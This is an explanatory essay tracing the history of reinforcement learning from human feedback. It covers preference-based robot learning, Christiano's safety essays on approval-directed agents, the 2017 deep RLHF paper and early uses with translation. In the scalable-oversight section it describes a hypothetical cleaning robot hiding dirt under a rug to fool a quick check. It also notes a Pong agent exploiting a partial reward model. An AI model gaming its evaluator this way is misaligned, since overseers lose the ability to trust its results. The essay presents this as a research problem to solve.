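Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four benchmark problems with a simulated expert. It took only about 15 answers to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart and about 20 to keep a bicycle upright. But the method depends on a sensible measure of distance between runs. Wilson and colleagues used ordinary straight-line distance, which works for a few angles and speeds. Wirth and colleagues point out that it is hard to use when a state has many dimensions. For example, two pictures of the same scene can differ in almost every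 pixel. The method also had no reward model. Wilson and colleagues did, however, design their questions around short excerpts, assuming that an expert can compare them, while Akrour and colleagues were still showing whole demonstrations.

### Learning a utility function

The Paris group's method is closest to RLHF. Its first version appeared in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), in the same conference volume as the paper by Cheng and colleagues. A robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a program fits a utility function to the rankings. The robot then practises on its own, scoring its attempts with the utility function, until it has a new behaviour to demonstrate.

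To score a behaviour, the program first has to describe it. Akrour and colleagues recorded the robot's sensor readings and motor commands and grouped similar ones together, which gave fewer than 1,000 typical situations. A demonstration became a list of the share of time the robot spent in each. Its utility was a weighted sum of these shares:

U = w₁ × (share of time in situation 1) + w₂ × (share of time in situation 2) + …

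The program chose the smallest weights that, as far as possible, made each preferred demonstration score at least 1 point higher than the one it was compared with.

Suppose there are only two situations, facing a wall and being in the open. In run A the robot faces a wall for 80% of the time and is in the open for 20%. In run B the shares are 30% and 70%, and the expert prefers B. The smallest weights that put B's score 1 above A's are −1 for facing a wall and +1 for being in the open. Run A then scores −0.6 and run B scores 0.4. A new run with shares of 10% and 90% would score 0.8, so the program can predict, without asking the expert, that the expert would prefer it to both.

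The robot's policy was a neural network with 121 adjustable numbers. The program varied these at random, tested the results and kept the variant with the best score, which included a bonus for behaviour unlike anything the expert had seen. In the main experiment it tested 70 variants for each one it showed the expert, who therefore had to judge only a small fraction of them. A reward model in RLHF reduces the number of human judgements needed in the same way.

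In that experiment, a robot with short-range infrared sensors had to cross a maze in which all places far from a wall looked alike to it. It reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 when the program sent every variant to the judge instead of using a learned utility. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned utility cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten. When Akrour and colleagues fitted the utility to the 121 numbers in the network instead of to the robot's behaviour, the program learned very little, because a small change in those numbers can completely change what a robot does.

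In all of these experiments, a formula took the place of a human judge. In the maze, it ranked a run higher if it got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. In the two-robot task, it measured how much of the arena the robots explored while they were close together. Akrour and colleagues also simulated the robots, although the method was meant for cases where no good simulator exists. They explained that this made the results reproducible.

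#### Choosing the next demonstration

The bonus for unfamiliar behaviour was a rough way to decide what to show next. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced it with a calculation. A handful of answers is consistent with many different sets of weights, and the program considers all of them. For each possible new demonstration, it asks how good the better of two options would be on average, the new one and the best so far:

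value of showing u = average over w of max( U_w(u), U_w(best so far) )

Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and the best demonstration so far is worth 5 under both. A safe new demonstration is worth 6 under both, so showing it has a value of 6. A risky one is worth 10 under one set and 0 under the other. Its average is 5, but if it is worth 0, the expert will reject it and the program will keep the old one, worth 5. Showing the risky one therefore has a value of 7.5, the average of 10 and 5. This is more than 6, so the program shows the risky one.

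Computing this exactly was too slow, so APRIL used an approximation. It was tested on Mountain Car and the cancer problem, again with simulated judges, and the results were averaged over 101 runs. It was compared with inverse reinforcement learning, which was given an expert's demonstration at the start. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in the second round for cancer treatment and after seven rounds on average for Mountain Car. APRIL had no demonstration and caught up after about 15 comparisons in both tasks.

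The cancer test also shows how little a simulated judge can establish. The judge preferred the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. That sum sets a fixed trade-off between two goals, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. The test showed that APRIL could recover a known formula from few answers, but not that doctors' preferences would be as easy to learn.

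#### People as judges

The group put people in the loop in *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013), a workshop paper. People make mistakes, so the method now included a model of them. If z is the true difference in utility between two demonstrations, and δ is the smallest difference that the expert never gets wrong, then

P(expert prefers the first) = 1/2 + z / (2δ), when z is between −δ and δ

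When δ is 1, an expert judges a difference of 0.5 correctly 75% of the time and a difference of 1 or more every time. δ is unknown, so the program averages over a range of values.

An e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, had to learn to drive up to another robot that had its lights on. After each demonstration, a person triggered the e-puck's front sensors to say it was the best so far, or its back sensors to say it was not. In all five training runs, the robot learned to reach its target after five judgements. In one run the person mistakenly preferred a worse demonstration, but the robot recovered after one more judgement.

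This is evidence that the loop worked with people, but only under very favourable conditions. The authors did the judging themselves. They had reduced the camera's view to 16 states and the robot's movements to five, and had given the program a table of how each movement changed the state.

In this paper, Akrour and colleagues also began using policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to improve the robot's policy. The 2011 and 2012 versions had only varied the policy at random and kept what scored well. With 16 states, each weight in the utility function could serve as the reward for being in one state, and policy iteration used these rewards.

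#### Programming by feedback

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, presented the same approach as a new way of programming, in which a computer writes its own program and the user only says whether the latest attempt is better. They reported these results, with the figures for Wilson and colleagues' method where the two had a task in common:

| Task | Judgements needed | Method of Wilson and colleagues |
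|---|---|---|
| Reach a square in a grid of 25 | 30 | Not compared |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 2 | About 15 |
| Keep a bicycle upright | 15 | About 20 |
| Move a Nao humanoid robot to a target pose, 13 states | 10 | Not compared |
| The same robot, 20 states | 24 | Not compared |

The judge was simulated in the first three tasks, and the paper does not identify who judged the Nao. The program learned to balance a pole from only two judgements, but it also started with a record of 33,000 movements of the cart and pole. It described each demonstration with nine features, one of them centred near the position in which the pole is balanced, so it only had to learn that this feature was the good one.

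The grid experiments also showed, unexpectedly, that the simulated user made more errors when the program underestimated the user's competence. The program then learned slowly and kept showing poor demonstrations, which were hard to tell apart. When it correctly assumed that the user was competent, it improved quickly, and its later demonstrations were easier to judge.

### Asking the most useful question

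An answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. They reach that limit only if each question splits the remaining possibilities in half, and asking a question whose answer is obvious in advance wastes the expert's time.

Christian Daniel and colleagues addressed this problem with ratings in *Active Reward Learning* (2014). Their task was robotic grasping, where a person can easily see whether a grip is good but it is hard to write a formula for it. They modelled the person's ratings with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learned from the predicted ratings. The program asked the person to rate only those attempts where the model was uncertain and the rating was likely to affect the policy. The learned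 reward function also worked for a similar grasping task.

This is very close to the later design of RLHF, except that it uses ratings. The reward model and the learning algorithm are separate, and people judge only a fraction of the behaviour, selected based on uncertainty. Wirth and colleagues mention it only as a related setting because its feedback is numerical. They note that ratings can always be turned into comparisons by seeing which is higher, but the ratings can't be recovered from comparisons alone.

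Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues worked on the same problem for comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). They wanted to learn how people would like a self-driving car to behave around other cars. The reward was a weighted sum of features, as in Akrour's work. Their method generated two new trajectories for each question, whereas other methods picked from runs the learner had already produced. It designed the trajectories so that either answer would eliminate as many of the remaining sets of weights as possible. In simulated driving, this reached the right weights faster than asking at random or choosing from a fixed collection. They also ran a study with real users.

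Sadigh and colleagues presented their paper in July 2017, a month after Christiano and colleagues released theirs, so it was parallel work, not a source for the Christiano paper. It is also evidence that interest in learning rewards from comparisons did not depend on a single group. Roboticists had their own reason to pursue it, because people can find it hard to demonstrate a driving manoeuvre or the motion of a robot arm with many joints.

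### Whether this literature is the origin of RLHF

In slides from 2024, Akrour treats RLHF as another name for PbRL and describes the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as one of the first implementations of PbRL with deep networks. If this is right, RLHF began in 2011 and later work only scaled it up. The claim depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

It is well established that all three groups were using comparisons as the only feedback by 2012, but earlier work makes it hard to date even this to 2011. In 2007, Eric Brochu and colleagues built a system that helped people find a good setting for computer-generated images. The user compared two images, and the system updated a model of the user's taste and used it to pick the next image to show. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that, as far as they knew, Brochu's group was the first to study this kind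 of loop. It was not reinforcement learning, because the task involved no sequence of actions. The survey by Wirth and colleagues also includes a 2010 method by Matt Zucker and colleagues for robots that walk over rough ground. It learned a utility function from comparisons of states, then used a planning algorithm and a known model of the robot's movements to find a route. The 2011 papers were therefore first only if planning with a known model does not count as reinforcement learning.

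A more selective test is whether a group learned a utility that stands in for the person. The Paris group did, but Cheng's group and Wilson's did not learn a score for behaviour. Crediting the reward model to "preference-based reinforcement learning" as a whole is therefore too broad.

Whether the Paris group's early work counts as reinforcement learning also depends on the definition. In 2011 and 2012 the group improved its policies by random variation and selection. Some researchers count this as reinforcement learning because it searches for a policy that earns a high return. A narrower definition requires an algorithm that works out how much each state or action contributes to later reward. By that definition, the group first combined comparisons, a learned reward and reinforcement learning in 2013, after Knox and Stone had run reinforcement learning on a learned model of human ratings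 in 2012. This makes the TAMER line the first to optimise a learned human reward with reinforcement learning, and the Paris group the first among these three to do so with comparisons.

These methods are also hard to credit as learning from human feedback because, according to Wirth and colleagues, researchers tested nearly all of them on standard toy problems, with preferences derived from a numerical reward that the learner could not see. People get bored, and their standards may change as the learner improves, but preferences derived from a fixed reward have neither problem. When researchers simulated errors, they used their own models of how people err. The experiments therefore show how many correct or nearly correct answers an algorithm needs, but provide little evidence about whether people can supply them.

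Several studies besides the e-puck work used human judgements before 2017. The survey describes work by Andras Kupcsik and colleagues (2015), who had a real robot arm hand a bottle to people who were sitting still or moving past. The recipients compared handovers and could also score them from 1 to 10. The robot's performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates. Ashesh Jain and colleagues (2013) had users re-rank or correct a robot arm's planned movements in household tasks, such as carrying a knife near a person. Christian Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012) used judgements that people had already made. They took annotators' symbols for good moves, mistakes and winning positions from databases of professional chess games and converted them into comparisons. With 2.12 million comparisons, far more than the later Atari work used, a program learned to evaluate positions almost as well as a near-optimal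 hand-written function.

The literature most lacked a utility function that could handle complicated behaviour. Most models were linear, meaning they added up features with a weight for each. The chess program had only 15 features. A linear model cannot learn that two things are good separately but bad together unless someone has already made their combination a feature. Some researchers used more flexible models. Kupcsik used a Gaussian process, and Fürnkranz and colleagues used a small neural network to predict preferences between actions. But according to the survey, Gaussian processes and similar methods needed too much computation for large problems, and few methods could learn a non-linear utility.

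This limitation also explains why the early methods needed so few answers. Wirth and colleagues put the usual number at 5 to 40. Akrour says in his slides that deep PbRL methods need more than 500, which he considers unrealistic for a single user. The early methods needed fewer partly because they chose their questions carefully, and partly because they had much less to learn. Finding the weights for nine features takes far fewer comparisons than finding the features as well.

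In 2012, Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues also applied preference learning to dialogue, converting people's numerical ratings of conversations into comparisons. According to the survey, their method did better than ordinary and inverse reinforcement learning. But it needed a fixed set of states and actions and a known table of transitions between states, so it could choose what kind of thing to say next but not compose a sentence. The Paris group has a strong claim to having designed the loop in which comparisons train a score and the score trains a policy. But neither its experiments nor its rivals' gave much reason to expect the loop to work when the policy was a large neural network and the behaviour was text.

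## What the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind took over and what it added

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues added deep neural networks to the Paris group's loop. Three of the six authors did the work at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the first author, came to the problem from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, and had been writing about it since 2014.

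### Approval as a safety proposal

Between 2014 and 2016, Christiano published informal essays on how people could keep control of very capable AI systems. Most writers on the subject assumed that such a system would pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals acceptable. Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, described an alternative in which an agent called Arthur has an overseer called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

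TAMER agents had followed almost the same rule since 2008. The main difference is that TAMER predicts the approval a trainer will signal with a key press within a second or so, while Arthur predicts the approval Hugh would give if he had plenty of time to think.

An agent can learn to predict such ratings only if somebody supplies enough of them. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, also on Arbital, assumes a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm and focuses on whether a method of control is "scalable", meaning that a system becomes more helpful as it becomes more capable. *Efficient feedback*, a third essay on Arbital, discusses the cost of the ratings.

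That essay uses the example of a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The usual approach was to have it imitate answers written by people. Christiano objected that this treats every other answer as worthless, however good, and that when a person would know the answer but the program didn't, the program would learn to guess instead of admitting ignorance. People could score the program's own answers instead, but they would have to keep scoring as the program changed.

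Christiano proposed training an "evaluator" to predict people's ratings and, at the same time, training the question-answering program on the evaluator's output. He was unsure whether the evaluator should score answers or compare them. Comparisons would let people become stricter as the program improved without having to keep adjusting a scale of scores. He also suggested asking people only about the most informative cases.

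This is a fairly complete sketch of RLHF for a language model. The essay refers to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell on imitation and describes active learning, in which a program chooses its own questions, as a standard research topic. It does not mention TAMER or preference-based reinforcement learning.

The omission is consistent with Christiano having reached the idea independently, but it doesn't prove that he did. Informal essays often leave out references, and people pick up ideas from conversations without learning where they came from. Even if he did reach it independently, the older work came first, since Christiano dates his first post on the topic to 2015, seven years after TAMER and four years after the Paris group's method. But independence would limit how much the older papers could have influenced the safety researchers, who would have had the basic idea without them.

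### Scalable oversight

Christiano's proposal reached a wider audience in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané. One of the five problems it describes is scalable oversight, or how to train a system when checking its work properly takes too long to do for every training example.

Suppose an office-cleaning robot should be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody will do this thousands of times, so the developers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot may then hide the dirt. If the user still inspects the office thoroughly now and then, the robot can learn when the quick check is reliable, and that leaving a mess under the rug lowers its reward.

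The paper turns this into a technical problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, drawing heavily on one of Christiano's essays. The agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its steps or attempts, but has to do well on all of them. It could ignore the steps or attempts without a visible reward, but would then learn very slowly. The first remedy the paper lists is to train a model that predicts the missing rewards. As an example with human feedback, the paper cites Daniel and colleagues' 2014 work on robotic grasping. Christiano and Amodei therefore knew of at least one of the older methods a year before they published their own.

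*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also proposes a series of experiments. Researchers could begin by training an agent to balance a pole, showing it the reward on a random 10% of attempts, and then try Atari games. If the agent needed few enough rewards, a person could provide them directly for a harder task such as robot locomotion. The 2017 paper covered all three kinds of task, with people judging the agent's behavior.

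### How the project began

Christiano started working full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He later recalled that before then, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many safety researchers, considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He was more interested in how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily judge. But every method he had in mind for this also relied on learning from expensive feedback, so he first wanted to show that the simple version worked.

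He considered using synthetic feedback, which a program calculates from a known reward. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using feedback from people from the start would be more compelling. Without this advice, the paper would have had the same main weakness as most earlier experiments on preferences, which relied on synthetic feedback.

The DeepMind authors also had some background in the problem. Shane Legg had given detailed comments on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Jan Leike had co-written a 2016 workshop paper on agents that are penalized for observing their rewards.

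### How the method works

Christiano and colleagues' system runs three processes asynchronously. In the first, the agent acts and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward. The second picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person. The third adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers. The agent keeps training while people watch clips, and uses each new version of the reward model when it is ready.

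Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose either clip, call it a tie or answer "can't tell". The program discards pairs marked "can't tell" and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. If the reward model predicted a 73% chance that the person would choose one of the clips, its loss on a tie is 0.81, compared with 0.69 if it predicted 50%. Training on ties therefore moves the two clips' scores closer together.

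The person judges only the whole clip, so the reward model has to learn which moments mattered. If people usually prefer clips in which an enemy ship explodes, whatever else happens, the model can most easily fit their answers by giving explosions a high reward.

#### Allowing for mistakes

In the Bradley–Terry model, errors almost disappear when one option is much better. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random:

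P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.1 × 0.5

A prediction of 73% becomes about 71%. The change matters more at the extremes, because no prediction can now go above 95% or below 5%. Suppose clip A's total is 10 points higher than clip B's and the person chooses B by accident. Under the plain formula, this answer adds 10 to the loss that training minimises. With the allowance for mistakes it adds 3, so training is less likely to distort the model's other scores to fit the mistake.

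#### Choosing the questions

The reward model averages the outputs of three neural networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. Their outputs therefore tend to be similar for familiar behaviour and to differ for the rest.

The program uses this disagreement to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, uses each network to predict how likely a person is to prefer the first clip, and selects the pairs with the most varied predictions. For example, it would select a pair with predictions of 90%, 50% and 10% over one with predictions of 90%, 85% and 80%. It would pass over a pair for which all three networks predicted 50%, since they may all be predicting a tie.

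#### Learning from a changing reward

The predicted reward changes throughout training, so an algorithm designed for a fixed reward may work poorly. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which directly make well-rewarded actions more likely, because earlier researchers had used them successfully with changing rewards. They used two existing algorithms, A2C for Atari and TRPO for the simulated robots, and kept the usual settings except for TRPO's bonus for continuing to try different actions.

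The researchers also asked for more comparisons at the beginning, when the reward model was still untrained, and fewer later on. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of behaviour from an untrained policy. In Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that judgements of the agent's current play carried enough weight.

An environment can also reveal the goal unintentionally. Atari games display the score, so Christiano and colleagues covered it with a black rectangle. A simulated robot's attempt normally ends when it falls over, which hints that falling is bad, so they removed these early endings.

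### What the agents learned

#### Simulated robots

The first experiments used eight standard tasks from a physics simulator, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. Each task had a known reward, which the agent could not see but the researchers could use to measure its success. For most tasks, the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They typically made each comparison in three to five seconds, so 700 comparisons took less than an hour.

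With 700 human comparisons, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except in the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this taught it better than the true reward's bonus for staying upright.

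Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, which is odd because the synthetic answers came from that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes success easier to find. In the conference version, they add that the scale of the rewards or the bonus for exploration might explain the difference.

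Another possible explanation comes from a referee, who suggested in the published conference reviews of Christiano and colleagues' paper that people may judge a clip partly by where it seems to be leading, so their preferences reflect long-term value as well as immediate reward. TAMER's interpreters disagreed about the same distinction. The referee's suggestion could help to explain the Ant result, but not the success of the synthetic comparisons, since the program that made them added up only the reward within each clip.

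These results are weaker evidence for deep reward models than they appear. Christiano and colleagues point out in a footnote that the true rewards in the robotics tasks were simple formulas, so a simpler reward model would have been enough. Each result from human feedback also came from a single training run, while the others were averages of five runs, and one of the authors judged the clips for two of the eight tasks.

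#### Atari games

Atari was a harder test because the reward model had to learn from screen pixels. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at normal speed. The 5,500 human comparisons covered about five hours of that play, or 0.55%.

With synthetic comparisons, the results varied considerably between games. Agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 comparisons. In Seaquest and Qbert they took longer to get near that level. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but never reached it.

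Human answers were usually about as good as synthetic ones or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human comparisons had the same effect as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the causes were errors, disagreements between contractors and uneven working hours, which could bunch many judgements into a short period of training. In the video game Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because clips of less than two seconds are too confusing to judge in that game.

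In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the true reward. The game gives points for passing other cars, which an agent that acts at random hardly ever does. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing, so the agent could start learning before it had passed a car.

#### Behaviour without a known reward

These tests all had a known reward, and the contractors' instructions closely followed it. For the hopping robot, the contractors were to prefer the clip in which it moved further right and to break ties by its height. The tests show that people can convey a goal by comparing clips, but someone who can write those instructions can probably also write a reward function.

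Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours that had no ready-made reward. A hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. In *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, Amodei, Christiano and Ray judged the backflip much more elegant than one produced by a reward function they had written by hand.

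The authors provided all the feedback for these three behaviours themselves. The paper gives evidence that contractors can teach goals with a known reward and that researchers can teach goals without one. It did not test whether outsiders can teach goals without a known reward, which is the case that would matter most in practice. Still, it had far more evidence from people than the e-puck experiment did.

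#### The cost of the judgements

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" argues that further reducing the number of questions put to people would save little, because their time already cost roughly as much as the computing. It estimates that a day of computing for one Atari agent cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

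Akrour's limit of 500 comparisons applies to a single user, who would not want to spend five hours teaching a robot. A company can pay contractors to make thousands of comparisons and spread the cost over every user of the finished system.

### Which parts made a difference

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed one at a time, using synthetic answers. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. Those comparisons covered only the play of an untrained agent, so the reward model captured only part of the goal. A policy trained on such a reward can end up behaving in ways that nobody has judged.

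The length of the clips also mattered. In the robotics tasks, performance was much worse when people judged single frames instead of clips, and getting the same results would have taken many more comparisons. A longer clip gave more information than a shorter one, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so a slightly longer clip took little extra time to judge. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew steadily with the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to use clips just long enough to reach that point.

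Choosing questions by disagreement was less successful, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and write that ideally they would have estimated how useful each answer would be, a more sophisticated method that Akrour and colleagues had used in 2012.

The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers also tested whether reward models learned better from comparisons than from numerical scores. In the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, neither was consistently better. But the scores were the true total rewards, which a program supplied without error, so the test doesn't show that comparisons are better than the kind of ratings that TAMER's trainers gave. On that question, the researchers reported only that they found it much easier for people to give consistent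 comparisons than consistent scores.

### What the authors acknowledged

Christiano and colleagues write that learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it "has been considered previously", and that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour and colleagues' papers of 2012 and 2014. They took their way of asking for feedback from Wilson and colleagues. They describe their "key contribution" as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and to much more complex behaviour.

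"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes how its experiments differed from those of Akrour and colleagues, who had worked on small sets of states or on movements with four degrees of freedom. The 2017 experiments used simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari agents with no hand-designed features. Akrour's experts judged whole attempts, whereas people in the 2017 experiments compared short clips, so about a hundred times as many comparisons took less than ten times as much human time.

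Wilson and colleagues had assumed that the program could put the agent into any state, so both runs in a comparison could start from the same place. This is hard to do in an Atari game, because most random arrangements of pixels could never occur in it. The clips in the 2017 experiments therefore usually started from different situations, and a judge might prefer one just because the agent was already winning. The contractors' instructions were to ignore how the agent had got there and to choose the clip in which "better things happen".

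Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that TAMER also learns a reward function from people. In the conference version, they list three differences: TAMER uses ratings, its trainer watches the agent as it acts, and its tasks take far less experience to learn. The second difference matters for how much human time training requires, because nobody could watch all of an Atari agent's play.

| Component | Earlier work | Change in 2017 |
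|---|---|---|
| Comparisons train a reward, and the reward trains a policy | Akrour and colleagues | Deep networks for both the reward and the policy |
| People compare short stretches of behaviour | Wilson and colleagues, with simulated judges | Real judges, and clips that start from different situations |
| A formula links rewards to choices | Bradley and Terry | An allowance for 10% random answers |
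| The program asks where it is uncertain | Daniel and colleagues, with ratings | Disagreement among three networks as the measure of uncertainty |
| A model of real people's judgements is the only source of reward | Knox and Stone | Comparisons instead of ratings, without watching all of the agent's behaviour |
| The evaluator and the agent learn in parallel | Proposed for question answering in *Efficient feedback* | A working system for robots and games |
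| A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy | A2C and TRPO | Almost none |

The conference version of the 2017 paper leaves COACH out of its related-work section, but the longer version posted online discusses it. The longer version objects that COACH learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, which would take far too much of the trainer's time on Atari games. It makes the same objection to 2011 work by Patrick Pilarski and colleagues, who had people train the controller of a prosthesis. The conference version is shorter throughout, so COACH was probably left out to save space.

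Neither version cites Cheng and colleagues' 2011 paper, but both cite the 2012 article in which the same group set out its full framework. Both discussions of earlier work omit Cobot and several studies in which people judged robots, including Kupcsik's study of bottle handovers and the Paris group's e-puck study. These omissions make it seem that there was less earlier evidence from real people than there was. But they hardly affect the credit for the basic approach, which the authors explicitly give to Akrour's group.

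The longer version doesn't cite Christiano's essays either. It connects the work to AI safety through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a few other works. From the references alone, a reader would conclude that the method came from preference-based reinforcement learning. The essays suggest that the authors had most of the plan before they found much of the technique in that literature, though neither the references nor the essays can establish how it happened.

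### Whether scaling up was an invention

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" credits the basic approach to others, so the claim that its authors invented RLHF depends on how much credit scaling deserves. The paper's three referees disagreed about this in 2017, though the conference accepted it. One recommended acceptance and predicted that the paper would get a lot of attention. Another wrote that it applied existing systems to much higher-dimensional problems, and called this a trivial extension without major difficulties. The third considered the contribution "rather incremental" compared with recent preference-based methods, and was less enthusiastic if the main novelty was just a neural network.

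The sceptical referees have a good argument, because almost every component in the table above had a precedent, and the experiments that removed parts of the method strengthen it. Collecting feedback throughout training and using short clips were both important, but neither was new. Akrour's robots had always alternated between practice and judgement, and Wilson and colleagues had designed their questions around short runs. Choosing questions by disagreement between networks was more distinctive, but it sometimes made the results worse. Christiano and colleagues also describe their work as part of a recent trend of scaling up inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning with deep networks.

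The older methods could not have handled these tasks with a bigger computer alone. The Paris group gave its e-puck a table of movements, which has no equivalent for the pixels of an Atari game. The reward model also had no ready-made features to weigh, so it had to learn from 5,500 answers what enemy ships were and that shooting them was good. Researchers therefore no longer had to choose features by hand for every new task.

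It was also uncertain whether this would work. A deep network can fit a few thousand answers in many ways, and a policy trained for 50 million steps has many chances to exploit the network's mistakes, as happened with the Pong agent that rallied forever. If Christiano remembers correctly, most researchers he asked expected the approach to be impractical. Yet two referees thought it a small step, though they had seen the results, and a successful extension often looks obvious afterwards. Christiano's recollection is weaker evidence than the reviews, because he wrote it down years later, in defence of his own work.

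Later researchers have mostly credited the paper with what its authors claimed. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, describes the 2017 method as a framework for bringing human preferences into deep reinforcement learning.

Going from 16 states to Atari was a substantial achievement, and the 2017 paper can reasonably be credited with inventing deep reinforcement learning from human comparisons, but not RLHF in general. The training loop already existed, and real people had already trained agents through a learned model of their judgements. The paper acknowledged both. Its system also lacked some of what RLHF later included, such as a pretrained model and a KL penalty. Anyone who counts the step from 16 states to Atari as the invention of RLHF would need a reason not to count the step from Atari to language as a second invention.

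## From game clips to text, up to InstructGPT

Christiano had language in mind before he worked on games. The main example in his essay *Efficient feedback* was a program that answers questions. But OpenAI did not publish a language version of its method until September 2019, and by then researchers outside the AI safety teams had tried reinforcement learning from people's reactions to text.

Reinforcement learning can train a program to write by treating each word as an action and giving a reward when the text is complete. From 2015, several groups trained programs this way, using automatic scores as the reward. These included BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. Both measure how much the program's text overlaps with one written by a person, which is a rough guide to quality. Romain Paulus and colleagues concluded in 2017 that training a summariser on ROUGE alone could make it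 worse.

### Ratings for translations

*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) proposed improving translation systems with quick ratings from users, because a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one. It came out in July 2017, a month after the paper by Christiano and colleagues, which it does not cite. Its abstract called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback" four years before the 2021 paper to which Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term.

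Nguyen and colleagues simulated human feedback by distorting BLEU scores to resemble human ratings. They rounded the scores to a few levels, made them harsher or more generous, and added random variation. They based the amount of variation on 7,200 sentences that several people had rated. With undistorted scores, one round of training raised the average score by 2.8 points for German to English and 1.1 for Chinese to English. Adding as much variation as in the real ratings reduced these gains by about 30%. Each rating went straight to the learning algorithm, without a reward model.

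*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to Spanish translations of product titles. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores did not correlate with the shoppers' scores. Shoppers may have been rating the product or its picture instead of the translation. The researchers fitted a reward model to the ratings, but its predictions barely correlated with them, and training on the ratings did not improve the translations.

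They had more success with searches. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers calculated the share of the title's words that also appeared in the search. Training with this share as the reward improved the translations. The reward was calculated by a formula from people's searches and clicks.

The failure with star ratings led two of the researchers to ask whether more careful collection would help. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 students rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 others compare the same translations in pairs. They then trained one neural reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. For the comparisons they used the Bradley–Terry model and cited Christiano and colleagues. Finally, they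 used each reward model to train a system that translated talks from German into English:

| Training | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 27.0 |
| Directly on the 800 ratings, without a reward model | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 |

A reward model can score any number of new translations, which probably explains why it helped more than using the 800 ratings directly. The advantage of ratings over comparisons is more surprising, given what Christiano and colleagues had reported. Students agreed with each other about equally often when rating translations as when comparing them. But researchers can correct for a consistently generous rater by rescaling that person's scores, and comparisons have no similar correction. With so few raters, the result is only weak evidence about which kind of feedback is better.

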